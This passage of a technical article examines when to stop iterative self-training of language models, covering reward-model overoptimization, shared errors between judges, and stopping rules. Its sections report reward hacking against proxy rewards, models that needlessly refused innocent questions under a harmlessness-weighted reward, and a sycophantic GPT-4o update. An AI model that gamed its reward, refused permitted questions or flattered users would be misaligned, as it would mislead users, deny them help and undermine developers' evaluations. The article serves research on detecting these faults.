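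A stricter check removes that problem. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *OptProver*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program verifies every step, so a lucky final answer is not enough to pass. The first round of expert iteration improved results the most, and later rounds continued to improve them by smaller amounts.

Expert iteration raised the share of 400 optimization theory problems that the model could prove from 13.3% to 28.8% with a small search budget, and from 32% to 50% with a budget 32 times as large. Li and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the remaining problems, which need longer proofs and leave little room for error.

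Filtering keeps successful proofs and discards the rest, including valid steps that did not lead to a proof. Also training the model to prefer steps from completed proofs over failed or unproductive alternatives raised the two success rates to 37.8% and 55.3%. The model could therefore still improve after the gains from filtering had shrunk.

These experiments suggest that a decline is possible but not inevitable. Proof checking rules out one cause, a reward that accepts wrong answers, but not overfitting to a small set of problems, which is the likelier cause of the early fall on APPS. A run in which every round helped also doesn't show what more rounds would have done.

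### Losing information by copying

A model can also get worse by training on its own outputs when there is no reward to exploit. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, analyse a case simple enough to solve exactly. A linear model learns to predict a number from noisy examples, with more input features than examples. It then labels fresh inputs, a new model learns from those labels, and the process repeats without any filtering.

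Each new model is trained on too few examples to recover the previous one completely, so it loses some of the noise from the original data and some of the real pattern. Losing noise improves its predictions, while losing the pattern makes them worse. Noise is spread over all directions in the space of inputs and disappears quickly. The pattern lasts longer if it lies along a direction in which the inputs vary a lot, because even a small sample captures that direction well.

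After t rounds of copying, the error from the lost pattern is

r²s(1 − (s/(s + τ))^(t+1))².

Here r² is the strength of the pattern, s is how many times more the inputs vary along the pattern's direction than along any other, and τ is the number of features per example minus one. This error grows with every round, while the error from noise shrinks by a factor of 1 + τ per round, apart from a small amount of new error that each copy adds.

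For example, with r² = 1, s = 25, τ = 1 and a noise variance of 1, the total error is 1.07 before any copying. It falls to 0.69 after one round and 0.62 after two, then rises to 0.71 after three and 0.91 after four. Two rounds are best, even though no faulty reward is being optimized. If the original examples had less noise, there would be less to remove, and the best stopping point would come sooner.

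The U-shaped error curve depends on the pattern lying along a favoured direction. When inputs vary equally in all directions, Wu and colleagues find that the error only rises or only falls. They also saw the U-shape outside the linear model, in an image classifier that started with moderately noisy labels and then repeatedly learned from its own. With much noisier starting labels, the improvement lasted longer.

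Wu and colleagues' optimal number of rounds doesn't apply to reward-filtered training, because a filter that checks answers brings in correct information from outside in every round. This should slow the loss, but a filter can protect only the abilities it checks. Wu and colleagues leave filtered labels to future work.

An experiment by Zhong and colleagues shows that this protection can be limited to the subject being trained. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics for three rounds with IRPO, a method that learns from pairs of correct and incorrect answers. Accuracy on new mathematics problems stayed between 91.4% and 92.0%. A developer who tested only mathematics would have seen this plateau and missed the decline on medical questions, which the training did not cover. Accuracy on those questions fell from 52.6% after the first round to 48.4% after the second and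 41.3% after the third.

A version of HSIR that also learned from pairs avoided this loss, keeping medical accuracy at about 53.5% in all three rounds, with mathematics scores as good or better. Zhong and colleagues don't isolate the reason. To explain better performance on unfamiliar tasks, they favour the idea that recovering answers to hard questions makes the training data more varied.

### New reward models between rounds

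The procedure described so far uses the same reward in every round. A developer can instead collect human comparisons of the current model's answers and train a new reward model on them before continuing. The new reward model's training data then covers the kind of answers it has to score, including those that the old one overrated.

Gao and colleagues extend their reinforcement-learning formula to this procedure. Suppose the model covers a total distance d in k iterations of equal length, each with a new reward model. Adding up the gain from k separate stretches of length d/k gives

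k · (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Training a new reward model for each of k iterations adds βd log k to the gold reward, compared with a single run over the same distance d. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, a single run peaks at d = 20 with a gain of 5, while four iterations over the same distance would gain about 12. The α term stays the same, so on this account new reward models reduce the damage from overoptimization but not the loss from ordinary noise in the scores.

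The result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the coefficients α and β stay the same across rounds, meaning each new reward model is as useful to the improved model as the first one was to the original. The second is that the distances from each round sum to the total distance. This is plausible for reinforcement learning, where KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. It is false for repeated best-of-n with a fixed reward, where four rounds of best-of-4 reach d = 2.13 instead of 4 × 0.80 = 3.20.

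The formula can't hold for many iterations, because the bonus grows without limit as k increases. Dividing a run into many short stretches also uses only the part of the curve near the starting point, where the formula is least believable because of its infinite slope.

Wolf and colleagues tested the procedure by running four iterations of reinforcement learning on a 410-million-parameter model. In each iteration, the gold model compared pairs of the current model's answers to 1,000 instructions, and they trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on these comparisons. They ran most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

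The new reward models helped considerably. In the first iteration, the gold reward fell below zero once the model had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth, when each run started again from the original model, the gold reward stayed positive even beyond that distance. The gap between proxy and gold scores also narrowed with each iteration. Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, not just the latest ones, gave the best results.

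For most versions, the improvement slowed after about three iterations, and some overoptimization remained after four. If the coefficients were constant, every iteration of the same length would add the same amount, which is hard to reconcile with this slowdown. The experiment used small models and reinforcement learning, so there is no particular reason to expect filtering to slow after three iterations too. The results do suggest that better reward models delay the plateau but do not prevent it.

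### Restarting from the original model or continuing

If fine-tuning made a model imitate the kept answers perfectly, the result would depend only on those answers, and it would not matter which model the developer fine-tuned in each round. In practice, the result also depends on the starting model. Fine-tuning the latest model again preserves what it has learned, including its bad habits, while restarting from the original model loses some of that progress.

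Wolf and colleagues tested restarting each time against continuing from the latest model, with the comparisons handled the same way in both. When they restarted, the gold reward improved with every iteration. When they continued from the latest model, it overoptimized in the first and second iterations, and the average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth, even though the reward models were new.

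As a compromise, they also tried starting each iteration from a blend of the previous iteration's starting and final weights. Performance improved steadily on average, and more so with a larger reward model, but the runs that had overoptimized badly did not recover. Restarting was still the most reliable choice.

Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to recover to a loss of variety in the model's answers. The best-of-n calculation shows how quickly that can happen. Suppose the faulty reward model places the best answer to a question at the 99th percentile. After four ideal rounds of best-of-4, the model is about 20 times as likely to write that answer as it was at the start. After five rounds it is only about one twenty-eighth as likely, and after six it will practically never write it. Filtering with a corrected reward model, which would rank the answer first, can't bring it back because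 the model no longer produces it.

Restarting also helps with abilities outside the training task. In Singh and colleagues' comparison of the two designs on programming, both did about equally well on new APPS problems, but the restarted model did substantially better on HumanEval. Singh and colleagues restart to limit how far the model drifts from the original.

However, restarting protects less in a filtering loop than in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues. There, the restarted model learns from a new reward model, and bad answers from the previous iteration are useful for training that reward model to score such answers lower. In the filtering loop, the previous model's answers are the training data. If the old reward model overrates them, they pass the filter and the restarted model learns the same faults. Zhong and colleagues observed the five-round decline even though they restarted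 every time.

### What it costs to stop late

On the toy curve, stopping at round three instead of round four loses about 0.01 of the gain, stopping at round five loses 0.04, and stopping at round six loses 0.12. These losses are modest if training ends there, and a developer who saved the model from round four can go back to it.

The loss is larger when later training builds on the overoptimized model. Its answers become the next round's training examples, and because those answers vary less, even a better reward model has little to select from. Wolf and colleagues therefore stress early stopping for any design that doesn't restart from the original model.

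Developers can limit the damage by saving the model and the kept answers from every round. If they discover a decline in round six, they can return to the model from round three or four, discard the examples that later models wrote, and sample again. This works much better than continuing from round six with a better reward model. Gains flatten before they turn into losses, so a developer who plans further training has good reason to stop when progress slows rather than wait for a clear decline.

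## What can a held-out reward model detect, and what does it miss?

To stop at the right round, a developer needs a measure that falls when the gold reward falls. A second reward model that isn't used in training is convenient because it can score thousands of answers from every checkpoint with little compute. It exposes mistakes that only the training proxy makes, but when both models make the same mistake, both scores keep rising while the answers get worse.

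### The split-data experiment

The Anthropic experiment that Lambert describes used this design. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wanted to know how far they could trust a reward model during reinforcement learning. Human comparisons of model snapshots throughout training are slow and expensive, so they also split their human comparison data in half. "Train" reward models, trained on one half, supplied the reward, while "test" reward models, trained on the other, only scored the results.

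They did this at seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one series, every language model trained against the 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in the other, each trained against a reward model of its own size. Test reward models of all seven sizes then scored every language model, which gave 49 combinations per series. Raw scores from different reward models aren't comparable, so the researchers subtracted each one's average score on a fixed set of several thousand samples.

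In every case, the train and test scores agreed closely at first, but the test score later fell below the train score. The gap opened after about 150,000 training samples. Larger reward models were more robust. Language models trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the largest test model. Larger test models also showed bigger differences between the language models they scored, which is useful in a stopping signal.

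A gap between the train and test scores means that some of the improvement in the train score doesn't appear in the test score. Quality may still be rising, because the test score can lag behind the train score while both increase. For example, a proxy that slightly overestimates every improvement diverges from the gold reward in the first round, long before the gold reward peaks.

Bai and colleagues warn that the experiment is not conclusive, since the train and test models may fail in the same ways. The way they trained the models makes this likely. They trained each reward model first to predict ordinary text, then on comparisons drawn from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and finally on the crowdworkers' comparisons. They split only the crowdworkers' comparisons between the train and test models, and both halves came from the same pool of crowdworkers following the same instructions.

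In a later run, the researchers did compare the reward model with people. Crowdworkers talked with two snapshots at a time and chose the better reply at each step. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, a chess scale on which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. The reward model predicted much larger gains than the crowdworkers' choices showed.

Much of that discrepancy came from the test conversations rather than from overoptimization. The reward model scored each snapshot on one reply, written at the end of a conversation produced by other models. In the crowdworkers' conversations, the snapshots had to build on earlier replies by the two models under test. Using the reward model to score the crowdworkers' conversations instead removed a significant part of the discrepancy. This reward model was the one used for training, but a separate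 one scoring the same prompts would have had the same mismatch. How well a stopping signal works therefore also depends on how closely its prompts resemble real use.

### Gold reward, shared error and own error

The score that each reward model gives an answer has three parts:

training proxy = gold reward + shared error + the proxy's own error

stopping signal = gold reward + shared error + the signal's own error

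If the crowdworkers overvalued length, reward models trained on either half of their comparisons will share that error. The training proxy may also have an error of its own, such as overrating answers that open with a compliment because of a few accidental examples in its half.

Filtering favours answers with high proxy scores. Each score is the sum of the gold reward, the error shared with the held-out model, and the proxy's own error, so filtering raises all three. It does not select for the held-out model's own error, which tends to average out over many answers. Subtracting the held-out score from the proxy score cancels the gold reward and the shared error, so the gap between the two curves can reveal the proxy's own error but not the shared error.

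Adding more reward models doesn't reveal the errors they all share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this by treating each score as the answer's true quality plus the model's error. Adding any quantity that varies from answer to answer to the true quality, and subtracting it from every model's error, leaves all the scores unchanged. So no calculation that uses only those scores can distinguish a real improvement from an error that all the models make. The developer needs outside evidence, such as known answers, or an assumption about how the errors behave.

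Their formulas also show the limits of averaging. If J judges have independent errors of their own plus one shared error, the variance of the average score's error is

Var(shared) + Var(own)/J,

and the expected disagreement among the judges, measured as the variance of their scores around the average, is

Var(own) × (J − 1)/J.

If the judges' shared error and each judge's independent error both have a variance of 1, the average of five judges has an error variance of 1.2, and the average of 100 judges still has 1.01. The expected disagreement among five judges is 0.8 and would stay the same if the shared error were ten times as large, so close agreement among judges does not show that they are right.

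### What shared error costs

On the toy curve, the gold gain is d − d²/4 and peaks at d = 2. Suppose the shared error adds c·d to the stopping signal, so that the signal increasingly overrates the model as it moves away from its start. The signal is then

(1 + c)d − d²/4.

The held-out signal's slope is 1 + c − d/2, so it peaks at d = 2 + 2c. Stopping there gives a gold gain of 1 − c², which is c² below the maximum.

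| c | Signal peaks at d | Nearest round of best-of-4 | Gain according to the signal | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 5 | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 7 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 4.00 | 0 |

A small shared error does little harm because the gold curve is flat near its peak. At c = 0.25, the developer stops about one round late and loses 0.06. The loss quadruples each time c doubles, so it is 0.25 at c = 0.5. At c = 1 the whole gain is lost, because the signal peaks only when the model is no better than it was before training.

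More validation prompts don't reduce this problem. With 100 times as many, random variation in the average score shrinks tenfold, so the developer can locate the signal's peak more precisely, but the peak is still at 2 + 2c, which is the wrong stopping point.

Only the part of the shared error that changes during training moves the signal's peak. If both reward models overrate every checkpoint by the same amount, the peak stays at d = 2. If both instead undervalue the improvement, c is negative and the signal peaks too early. At c = −0.5, it peaks at d = 1, where the gold gain is again 0.75.

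Even a flawed held-out signal can be much better than none. At c = 0.5, it stops the run in about the seventh round, with three quarters of the possible gain. A developer who kept training through round twelve because the training proxy was still rising would have almost none of that gain left.

We can estimate c roughly by assuming that quality and the errors are independent and normally distributed. Filtering on the training proxy then raises each in proportion to its variance, so near the start of the toy curve, where the gold gain has a slope of 1, c is the variance of the shared error divided by the variance of quality. For example, c is 0.5 if the shared error has half the variance of quality. The shared error could grow faster later in training, because both reward models may misjudge unusual answers in the same way. The signal would then peak even later than the formula predicts.

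### How much error do reward models share?

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of shared pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from general text. They pretrained five versions of a model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each version five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each task and size.

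On ordinary validation data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. For summaries, the largest ones, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Differences appeared when one reward model picked the best of up to 64 answers and the others scored its choices. Models from the same pretraining run as the one that picked scored those choices higher than models from other runs did, even at the largest size. Two reward models from different pretraining runs also chose different winners among 16 answers more than half the time, both for summaries and for helpful dialogue.

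On this evidence, Eisenstein and colleagues argue that the Anthropic experiment may have understated the problem, because its train and test models shared pretraining data. As a remedy, they optimized against the combined score of five reward models from different pretraining runs. This worked better than a single reward model or an ensemble from one pretraining run, but some faults remained. Models tuned for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, models tuned for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants overused formulaic layouts. Combining the reward models didn't fix these faults because all five had similar weaknesses.

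Coste and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion with reward models that had even more in common. Their five reward models shared a pretrained model and a set of training comparisons, and differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. Scoring each answer by the lowest of the five scores removed overoptimization from best-of-n, even when 25% of the comparison labels were wrong. Averaging the scores did not remove it when the labels were noisy. Taking the lowest score helps only if at least one model correctly gives a bad answer a low score, which means that much of the error in this experiment must have been specific to individual models.

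The labels probably explain part of the difference between the two findings. Coste and colleagues used one gold reward model to supply the labels and judge the final answers. Some labels were wrong at random, but there were no human labellers with a consistent preference for length or flattery that all five reward models could learn. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human judgments for summaries and dialogue. Experiments with an artificial gold reward are therefore likely to overstate how independent a held-out reward model would be in practice.

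A reward model also inherits preferences from the language model it starts as. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma, two families of open language models, by having them score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. One developer had trained a reward model on each family with the same preference data, and the Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest while the Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest. The difference between the families appeared again when the researchers trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and it was hard to train away.

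For a different bias, the training data mattered more than the base model. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) tested whether changing the racial or gender group named in a prefix changed a reward model's preference when the response stayed the same. The base models started with different preferences but converged on similar ones after reward-model training.

The two results are compatible because they concern different biases. Together they suggest that a stopping signal should differ from the training proxy in both base model and preference data. If only one differs, the other remains a source of shared error.

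### Judges from different companies

Developers often use a general-purpose language model as the held-out judge, giving it written instructions instead of training it as a reward model. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) used pairs of answers with trusted labels to test whether a judge from another company makes different mistakes.

Five open models, each given two styles of instruction, served as ten judges. On 1,133 pairs, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. By the standard formula for correlated measurements, the ten judges carry about as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or roughly 3.5, independent ones.

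The most accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. This implies that when one of the three is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. Using judges from different developers made little difference. Across six frontier judges, the average correlation was 0.42 for pairs of judges from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models.

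Frontier judges shared far less error with open models, with an average correlation of 0.07. The open models were right only about 66% of the time with the same style of instruction, but independence can matter more than accuracy when choosing a stopping point. If a judge reverses 34% of comparisons regardless of what the training proxy gets wrong, the measured differences between checkpoints shrink to about a third of their true size, but the best checkpoint remains the best. The developer needs about seven times as many comparisons as with a judge that is 92% accurate. If a judge shares the proxy's errors, the wrong checkpoint can score highest, and more comparisons won't correct this.

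That calculation assumes that the weaker judge's error rate stays the same throughout training, which may not be true. A low correlation with the training proxy also doesn't guarantee that a judge measures the right thing. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families, both intended as references for quality. The models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one model must have been a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts.

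Some of the measured correlation may come from the reference labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of automated judge, and found that the two kinds also made correlated errors. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Possible reasons include shared training data, unwritten conventions that human raters followed, and cases on which the raters disagreed. Afrin and Shihab prove that random error in the reference looks exactly like an error shared by every judge. But label error probably isn't the main explanation for the results from the ten open judges, because when Hossain and colleagues deliberately reversed up to 10% of their labels, the average correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226.

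A judge can also share errors with the model it is judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language-model judges overstate the accuracy of weaker models because they accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company or family. A developer who judges a model's checkpoints with a larger model from the same family could therefore get inflated scores, even if the training proxy is unrelated to both models.

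Apart from the best-of-n experiments, these studies mostly measured errors on fixed sets of questions or answers. The filtering loop produces answers that exploit the training proxy's errors, and the judges may agree more or less about those answers than about a fixed set. The correlations are good evidence that shared error is common, but they can't be converted directly into a value of c for a particular run.

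### A held-out scorer that exposed needless refusals

In an October 2026 experiment, a separate reward model revealed a serious fault. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to balance helpfulness against harmlessness in proportions the user sets in the prompt, for example 80% harmless and 20% helpful. They compared their method with several others, then rescored all the finished answers with reward models that none of the methods had used in training.

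When most of the weight was on harmlessness, the trained models refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward scored these refusals positively, while the held-out scorer scored them negatively. Every method in the comparison had this problem, so it came from the reward model rather than from any one optimization method.

That reward model had learned from the harmlessness comparisons published by Bai and colleagues, who describe a likely reason it overrated refusals. They had asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful replies and choose the more harmful of two. The data contained many examples of what to avoid but little about how to answer a sensitive question well, and a flat refusal is an easy way to avoid harm. Some of their early models had recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The scorer that exposed the fault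 came from a different project. A test model trained on the other half of the same data would probably have overrated refusals too, and so missed the fault.

Detecting this fault depended as much on the questions as on the scorer. Lee and colleagues did not see it on a second dataset, where the questions really were harmful and refusing was correct. A developer who had used the same held-out scorer only on those questions would have missed it.

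The researchers scored finished models and did not use the held-out scores to stop training. The experiment shows that the signal could detect the fault, but not whether it would have done so early enough to save a good checkpoint.

### Release checks that missed flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks did not stop the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. Among other changes, the update added a training reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

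OpenAI judges its user trials partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The favourable results for this update came from new user data, but they had much the same bias as the training reward (a large c in the toy curve), because people often approve of answers that agree with them.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of the model changes over time. A flattering answer may please someone immediately but serve them badly over a month, and a short trial mainly measures the immediate effect.

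The offline evaluations did not test for flattery, so the best warning was the expert testers' unease. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI has since said it will add tests for flattery to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release if experts' impressions are bad, even when user trials look good.

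### Llama 2's second reward model

In 2023, Meta trained successive versions of its Llama 2 chat models by repeated filtering and fine-tuning, adding reinforcement learning only towards the end. The developers worried that their own reward models would diverge from human preferences as training continued, so they also scored the results with a more general reward model trained on a variety of public datasets.

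They saw no divergence between the two reward models' scores, and suggested that repeatedly updating the reward model used for filtering may have helped prevent it. At each stage, they filtered with the best reward model then available. The second reward model was trained on different comparisons, which made it a stronger check than one trained on a separate split of the same dataset. Still, the agreement could mean either that the fine-tuned model had improved or that both reward models had overrated it.

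Llama 2's lead over ChatGPT was larger when Meta's own reward model judged the answers than when GPT-4 did, although GPT-4 also preferred the final version of Llama 2 in more than 60% of comparisons. By reading the answers, the developers noticed that the third version was worse at writing rhyming poems than earlier ones, so they added the best answers from all previous versions to the training data. The average reward can keep rising despite a loss like that if enough other answers improve.

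### Which signal exposes which fault

The table applies when the developer scores every checkpoint on new questions that resemble real use. "Own errors" are mistakes that only the training reward model makes.

| Stopping signal | Overfitting to training questions | Own errors of the training reward model | Bias in its preference data | Bias from its base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training reward model itself | Yes | No | No | No |
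| Reward model from the other half of the data, same base model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reward model with the same data, different base model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, unless both base models have it |
| Reward model with different data and a different base model | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless both datasets have it | Yes, unless both base models have it |
| AI judge from another company | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
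| Questions with known answers | Yes | Only if it makes answers wrong | Only if it makes answers wrong | Only if it makes answers wrong |
| Human comparisons of checkpoints | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the new judges have it too | Yes, unless the judges have it too |

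## Which rules are used to decide when to stop?

The developer scores each checkpoint on the held-out signal and applies a stopping rule to those scores to decide when to stop. The scores are noisy, so two sensible rules can lead to different checkpoints from the same run. Most of these rules come from ordinary neural-network training, where developers were already using them in the 1990s to limit overfitting.

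### Training time against quality

The textbook method is to set aside a third of the data, measure the error on it every few epochs (passes through the training data), and stop as soon as the error is higher than at the previous check. The developer then restores the weights from that previous check. This works if the error on the held-out data falls smoothly and then rises.

Prechelt, in *Early Stopping* (1998), plots a real run in which the validation error had 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400. The lowest error came at epoch 205. Stopping just after the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, would have taken about a seventh of the time needed to train to epoch 400 and left the validation error about 1.1% higher.

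Prechelt compared 14 versions of three rules in 1,296 training runs on 12 problems. The first rule stops when the validation error exceeds its lowest value so far by a set percentage. The second divides that excess by a measure of how fast the training error is falling, which delays stopping while the network is learning quickly. The third stops when the validation error has risen at several checks in a row, however small the rises. All three return the weights with the lowest validation error, so stopping late wastes time but doesn't produce an overfitted network.

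Prechelt compared 14 versions of stopping rules. The slowest version gave a test error about 4% lower than the fastest, but training took four times as long. In 59% of runs, the fastest version found the lowest validation error that any of the 14 reached, and the slowest did so in 80%. No type of rule had a large advantage over the others. Prechelt advised stopping quickly unless the small improvement was worth the extra time.

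The trade-off is different in a filtering loop because a held-out reward model may share errors with the training proxy. A developer who waits for its peak may then train well past the peak in gold reward. Prechelt's validation error was an unbiased estimate of the error he wanted to minimize, as long as the validation data were representative, so its minimum was worth looking for. His networks also trained for up to 3,000 epochs, whereas a filtering loop may have only three to ten rounds, each of which needs new answers to every question. With so few rounds, a rule that waits for three bad checks may never stop the run.

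### One series of noisy scores

Suppose a developer runs eight rounds of best-of-4 on the toy curve and scores each checkpoint with a held-out reward model that has no shared error. The scores below are invented, with about as much noise as an average over 300 answers per checkpoint would have.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out score | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
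| Gain in gold reward | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

The developer sees only the upper row. These are the results of applying each rule to it:

| Rule | Rounds trained | Round kept | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first drop | 3 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Stop after two rounds without a new best score | 4 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Stop after three rounds without a new best score | 8 | 5 | 0.95 |
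| Stop after two drops in a row | 7 | 5 | 0.95 |
| Stop when the score is over 10% below its best | 6 | 5 | 0.95 |
| Train for eight rounds and keep the best score | 8 | 5 | 0.95 |
| Keep the last checkpoint that scores at least 0.85 | 8 | 6 | 0.88 |
| Train for three rounds | 3 | 3 | 0.99 |
| Stay within 4 nats of the starting model | 3 | 3 | 0.99 |
| Train for eight rounds and keep the last | 8 | 8 | 0.65 |

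Stopping at the first drop takes the least compute of the rules that use the scores, but it is also the most vulnerable to noise. In this series the score falls from 0.96 to 0.91 while the gold reward rises from 0.90 to 0.99. With errors this large, the score will fall between rounds two and three about one time in eight. Between rounds three and four it will fall nearly half the time, because true quality hardly changes there. For the same reason, stopping by mistake at that point loses very little quality.

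A patience rule stops training after a set number of evaluations without a new best score, then returns the best checkpoint so far. With a patience of two, the developer runs one more round but still keeps round two, because neither 0.91 nor 0.94 beats 0.96. With a patience of three, the developer continues past the dip and reaches round five, but then has to run three more rounds without a new best score before stopping.

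Small differences in how a stopping rule is worded can change when the run ends. A developer who waits for two drops in a row starts counting again at round four, because the score rises from 0.91 to 0.94, and stops after round seven. A developer who ignores drops of less than 10% stops after round six and keeps the same checkpoint. Setting that threshold requires some idea of how noisy the scores are, since a 5% threshold would have stopped the run at round three.

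How much training a patience setting covers also depends on how often the developer evaluates, because two evaluations may span two whole rounds or a small part of one. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) tests this with a signal that estimates how much a model can still learn from its own data and needs no validation set. The rule stops training when the signal has stayed below a threshold for two consecutive rounds. It stopped at the same checkpoint whether the signal was measured over windows of half a round or one round, and one checkpoint later with windows of two rounds. When the loop switched to a new task and the signal still relied on a proxy fitted to the old one, the alarm came two rounds after performance had peaked.

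Training to the end and keeping the best checkpoint takes the most computing time and storage, and it makes it more likely that some checkpoint will score high by chance. Round five is selected here partly because its score is 0.07 too high. The next section covers this effect.

Keeping the last checkpoint above a threshold means going past the peak, so it is a poor rule for the main measure of quality. It makes more sense for a measure the developer only wants to protect, such as accuracy on medical questions while training on mathematics, because training can continue for as long as the threshold allows. The threshold has to correspond to a known level of quality, though, and raw reward-model scores usually don't. In this series, a threshold of 0.70 selects round seven, and no checkpoint reaches 1.05.

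### Deciding on a budget in advance

Training for three rounds gives the best result among the rules in the table because the rule doesn't use the scores, so noise in them can't affect when training stops. But three rounds works well only for this curve and this amount of sampling. With 64 answers per question, three would be far too many.

A KL budget adjusts for the amount of sampling. A limit of 4 nats allows three rounds of best-of-4 or one round of best-of-64, and the gain is 0.99 either way. The budget doesn't adjust for the quality of the reward model. If β were half as large, the same limit would still allow only three rounds of best-of-4, for a gain of 1.38, although a gain of 2 would be possible.

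The budget therefore has to come from experience with similar runs. *From Memorization to Creativity* (2026) gives one example, a loop in which a language model repeatedly designs neural networks and trains on the successful designs. The researchers ran 22 cycles, four of them only to confirm that the results had levelled off. For future runs, they recommend stopping when average accuracy has improved by less than 0.5 percentage points over three cycles and the share of good designs has stabilized.

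This rule, applied afterwards to their own run, would have stopped it at cycle 18 or 19, saved about 18% of the compute and given results within one percentage point of the final ones. They chose the rule after seeing the data, so this is an illustration rather than a test. A plateau rule like this suits a curve that is flat near its peak, because it can stop a run before any decline is visible. It can also stop a run too early, when progress has only slowed temporarily.

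*SimHack* (2026) tries to predict, before a run begins, the first training step at which at least half of the sampled outputs will earn reward by exploiting a flaw in it (reward hacking). It models how reward hacking spreads in a few reference runs of reinforcement learning, then simulates the planned run with different settings. A developer who wants to stop before reward hacking is that widespread would need to set the training budget well below the predicted step. Repeated runs with identical settings also reach that level of hacking at different times, so a budget copied from a single earlier run needs a safety margin.

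### Fine-tuning while validation reward improves

The ReST-EM algorithm of Singh and colleagues combines two of these rules. It runs a fixed number of rounds, and within each round it fine-tunes the model "while reward improves" on a validation set. Read literally, this means fine-tuning stops at the first drop in reward. After the last round, the algorithm returns the latest model.

The validation check applies only within a round. Suppose validation accuracy peaks at 40% in round one and at 38% in round two. Fine-tuning stops at the peak both times, but the algorithm returns the round-two model, which is worse. Changing the length of the second round wouldn't have helped, because the problem is the training data that round one produced.

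This resembles what happened on the APPS programming problems, where the second round lowered the test scores. A developer can remedy this by recording the final validation score of each round and returning the model with the highest score, which requires no new scoring. Because the validation reward is the training reward applied to new questions, this protects only against overfitting.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

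In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a stopping rule that needs an upper limit on how much the proxy can differ from the true reward, but no held-out score.

The setting is a small environment, such as a grid maze, with a finite number of situations and actions. A list of numbers can describe any policy (way of choosing actions) there. Each number is how often the policy takes a particular action in a particular situation, with later steps counting for less. A reward function is a list of the same length, with one reward for each action in each situation. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the policy's expected reward.

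Policies and rewards are therefore vectors in the same space, and the difference between two rewards is measured by the angle between them. Before measuring it, the researchers remove any part of a reward that doesn't affect how policies compare. At an angle of 0°, the proxy and the true reward rank all policies in the same order. The rule assumes the angle between these two rewards is at most θ.

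If the next training step moves the policy at an angle φ from the proxy, the step's angle from the true reward is at most φ + θ. The step can't lower the true reward if this sum is 90° or less, but above 90° it would lower at least one of the true rewards that the assumption allows.

The developer can work out φ from the proxy score. The proxy gain per unit of distance moved is ‖R₁‖ cos φ, where ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy vector and also the fastest rate at which any step can raise the proxy score. At the limit, φ = 90° − θ, and the cosine of that angle is sin θ. The rule is to stop before the first step for which

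proxy gain / distance moved < ‖R₁‖ sin θ.

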